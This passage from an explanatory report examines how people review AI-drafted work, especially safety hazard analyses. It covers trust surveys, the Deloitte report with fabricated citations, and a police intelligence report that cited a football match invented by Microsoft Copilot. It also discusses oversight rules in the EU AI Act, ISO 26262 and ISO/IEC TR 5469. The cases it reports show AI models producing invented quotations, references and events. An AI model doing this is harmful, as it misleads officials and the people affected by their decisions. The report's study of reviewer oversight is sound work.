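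Four participants trusted the tool most where it drew on existing structured data and least where it had to infer details of undocumented systems. One put their trust at about 90% for the broadest diagrams and 60% to 70% for the most detailed. It seems sensible to divide attention the same way in a hazard table, because a component name copied from a design database needs less scrutiny than a controllability rating the model inferred. The tool also helps reviewers find gaps by inserting a visible "to do" marker where it lacks information, instead of plausible filler.

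One participant warned that a polished document can discourage checking. Another said they used to ask whether a proposed design would work in production, but now found themselves checking whether the arrows in the diagrams were correct. Siddique predicts this kind of shift in attention, though this is only one person's account.

Requiring users to approve an AI tool's work does not seem to stop some of them from trusting it without further checking. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes with CoSLR, a tool that drafts reviews of research literature. Users must approve the search, the selection of papers and the final report, but can approve each with a single confirmation. In the survey, 35% of participants rated their trust in summaries "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5.

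That result concerns attitudes, since nobody recorded whether participants opened the sources. Some may also have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the three checkpoints. In the same survey, 69.8% wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand, but only a record of what people opened, changed and rejected could show whether they would use them.

*Probing the Future of Meta-Analysis* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did record some checking. Eight researchers spent a week with a writing tool that let them mark a claim and have AI agents look for evidence for and against it. They made 105 such checks, about two per person per day. In a workshop afterwards, they said direct links to the original text and a clear structure made the tool easier to trust. One researcher said they would trust an answer about sample size more if they knew the tool had read the paper's methods section.

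Cheng and colleagues had encouraged the researchers to check claims they felt unsure about. This saves time, but it misses errors in claims that people feel sure about, such as the circular models in the notebooks. Most of the researchers also accepted 70% to 80% accuracy for exploratory work such as sorting papers into categories, because they could discard a bad attempt. That accuracy is also reasonable for a first list of hazards, as long as nobody later treats it as the approved list.

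### False references in official reports

In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of the 440,000 Australian dollars it had received for a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report examined an IT system that helps impose penalties on welfare recipients. According to the Associated Press, the report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic work that did not exist. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI language model, supplied through Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors.

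The report had passed through both the firm and the department before publication. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, then noticed that it credited a law professor with a book outside her field. Rudge knew the field well enough to be sure no such book existed. A reviewer without that knowledge could have found the error by looking up the reference, but only with a reason to doubt it or a rule to check every reference. The department said the recommendations had not changed, so a reviewer reading mainly for the conclusions would have had little reason to check a footnote.

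In the second case, West Midlands Police in England gave a local safety advisory group an intelligence report in 2025 about a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group decided that the visiting team's supporters should not attend. The report's evidence included an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place.

Chief Constable Craig Guildford first told members of Parliament that the mistake came from an internet search. In January 2026, he apologised in a letter to the Home Affairs Committee and said the mistake had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. A review by the police inspectorate found that confirmation bias had affected how the force gathered and presented its evidence. The invented match supported a decision the force already favoured, which may be why nobody checked whether it had happened.

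Neither case shows how often such errors get through, because undiscovered errors don't get reported. Both errors were also unusually easy to prove, since this only required checking whether a book or a football match existed. The same reviewers could miss a controllability rating that is one step too low, with no obvious sign of the error until an accident.

### What the rules ask of a reviewer

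Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

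These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as some AI in critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Even then, Article 14 may not cover much of this work. It would apply to a high-risk AI system that controls part of a power grid, for example, but probably not to a general-purpose model that an engineer used to write the grid's hazard analysis. That model is not part of the finished system, although its mistakes could end up there.

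Awareness is also a weak requirement. Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, and the physicians in Pakistan whose accuracy fell after bad advice had completed 20 hours of training on AI. A company could train every reviewer about automation bias and give them a button to reject the output but still not know what share of errors they catch, and the wording of Article 14 does not require it to find out.

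The Act has a stricter rule for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This guards against one person's lapse of attention, but both people may see the system's suggested match before they judge, so they could make the same mistake.

ISO 26262, a functional safety standard, similarly requires hazard analyses to be reviewed by someone independent of the people who wrote them. It defines independence by department, management and authority over the product's release. An author and a reviewer from separate departments would meet that definition even if both had started from the same AI draft, and both could overlook the wet bend that the draft left out.

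The standard also has rules for software tools, which engineers could apply to a model that drafts safety documents. They first ask whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it could, they judge how likely the tool's errors are to be prevented or caught. If they have high confidence in this, the tool needs no further qualification. If their confidence is medium or low, the company has to justify using the tool, for example by testing it or evaluating how its maker developed it.

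A carmaker could argue that its AI model needs no qualification under ISO 26262 because an expert checks every field of the hazard tables it drafts, which makes confidence in detecting errors high. The standard does not define what catch rate counts as high. The argument would be reasonable for an integrity level that a program recalculates from the lookup table. It would be much weaker for controllability ratings, unless the company had measured how many wrong ratings its reviewers find.

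*Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) gives more specific guidance. It covers using AI to design and develop safety functions as well as using it inside them. It is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no binding requirements. A regulator or customer who wants evidence that reviewers catch errors in AI drafts would have to ask for it separately.
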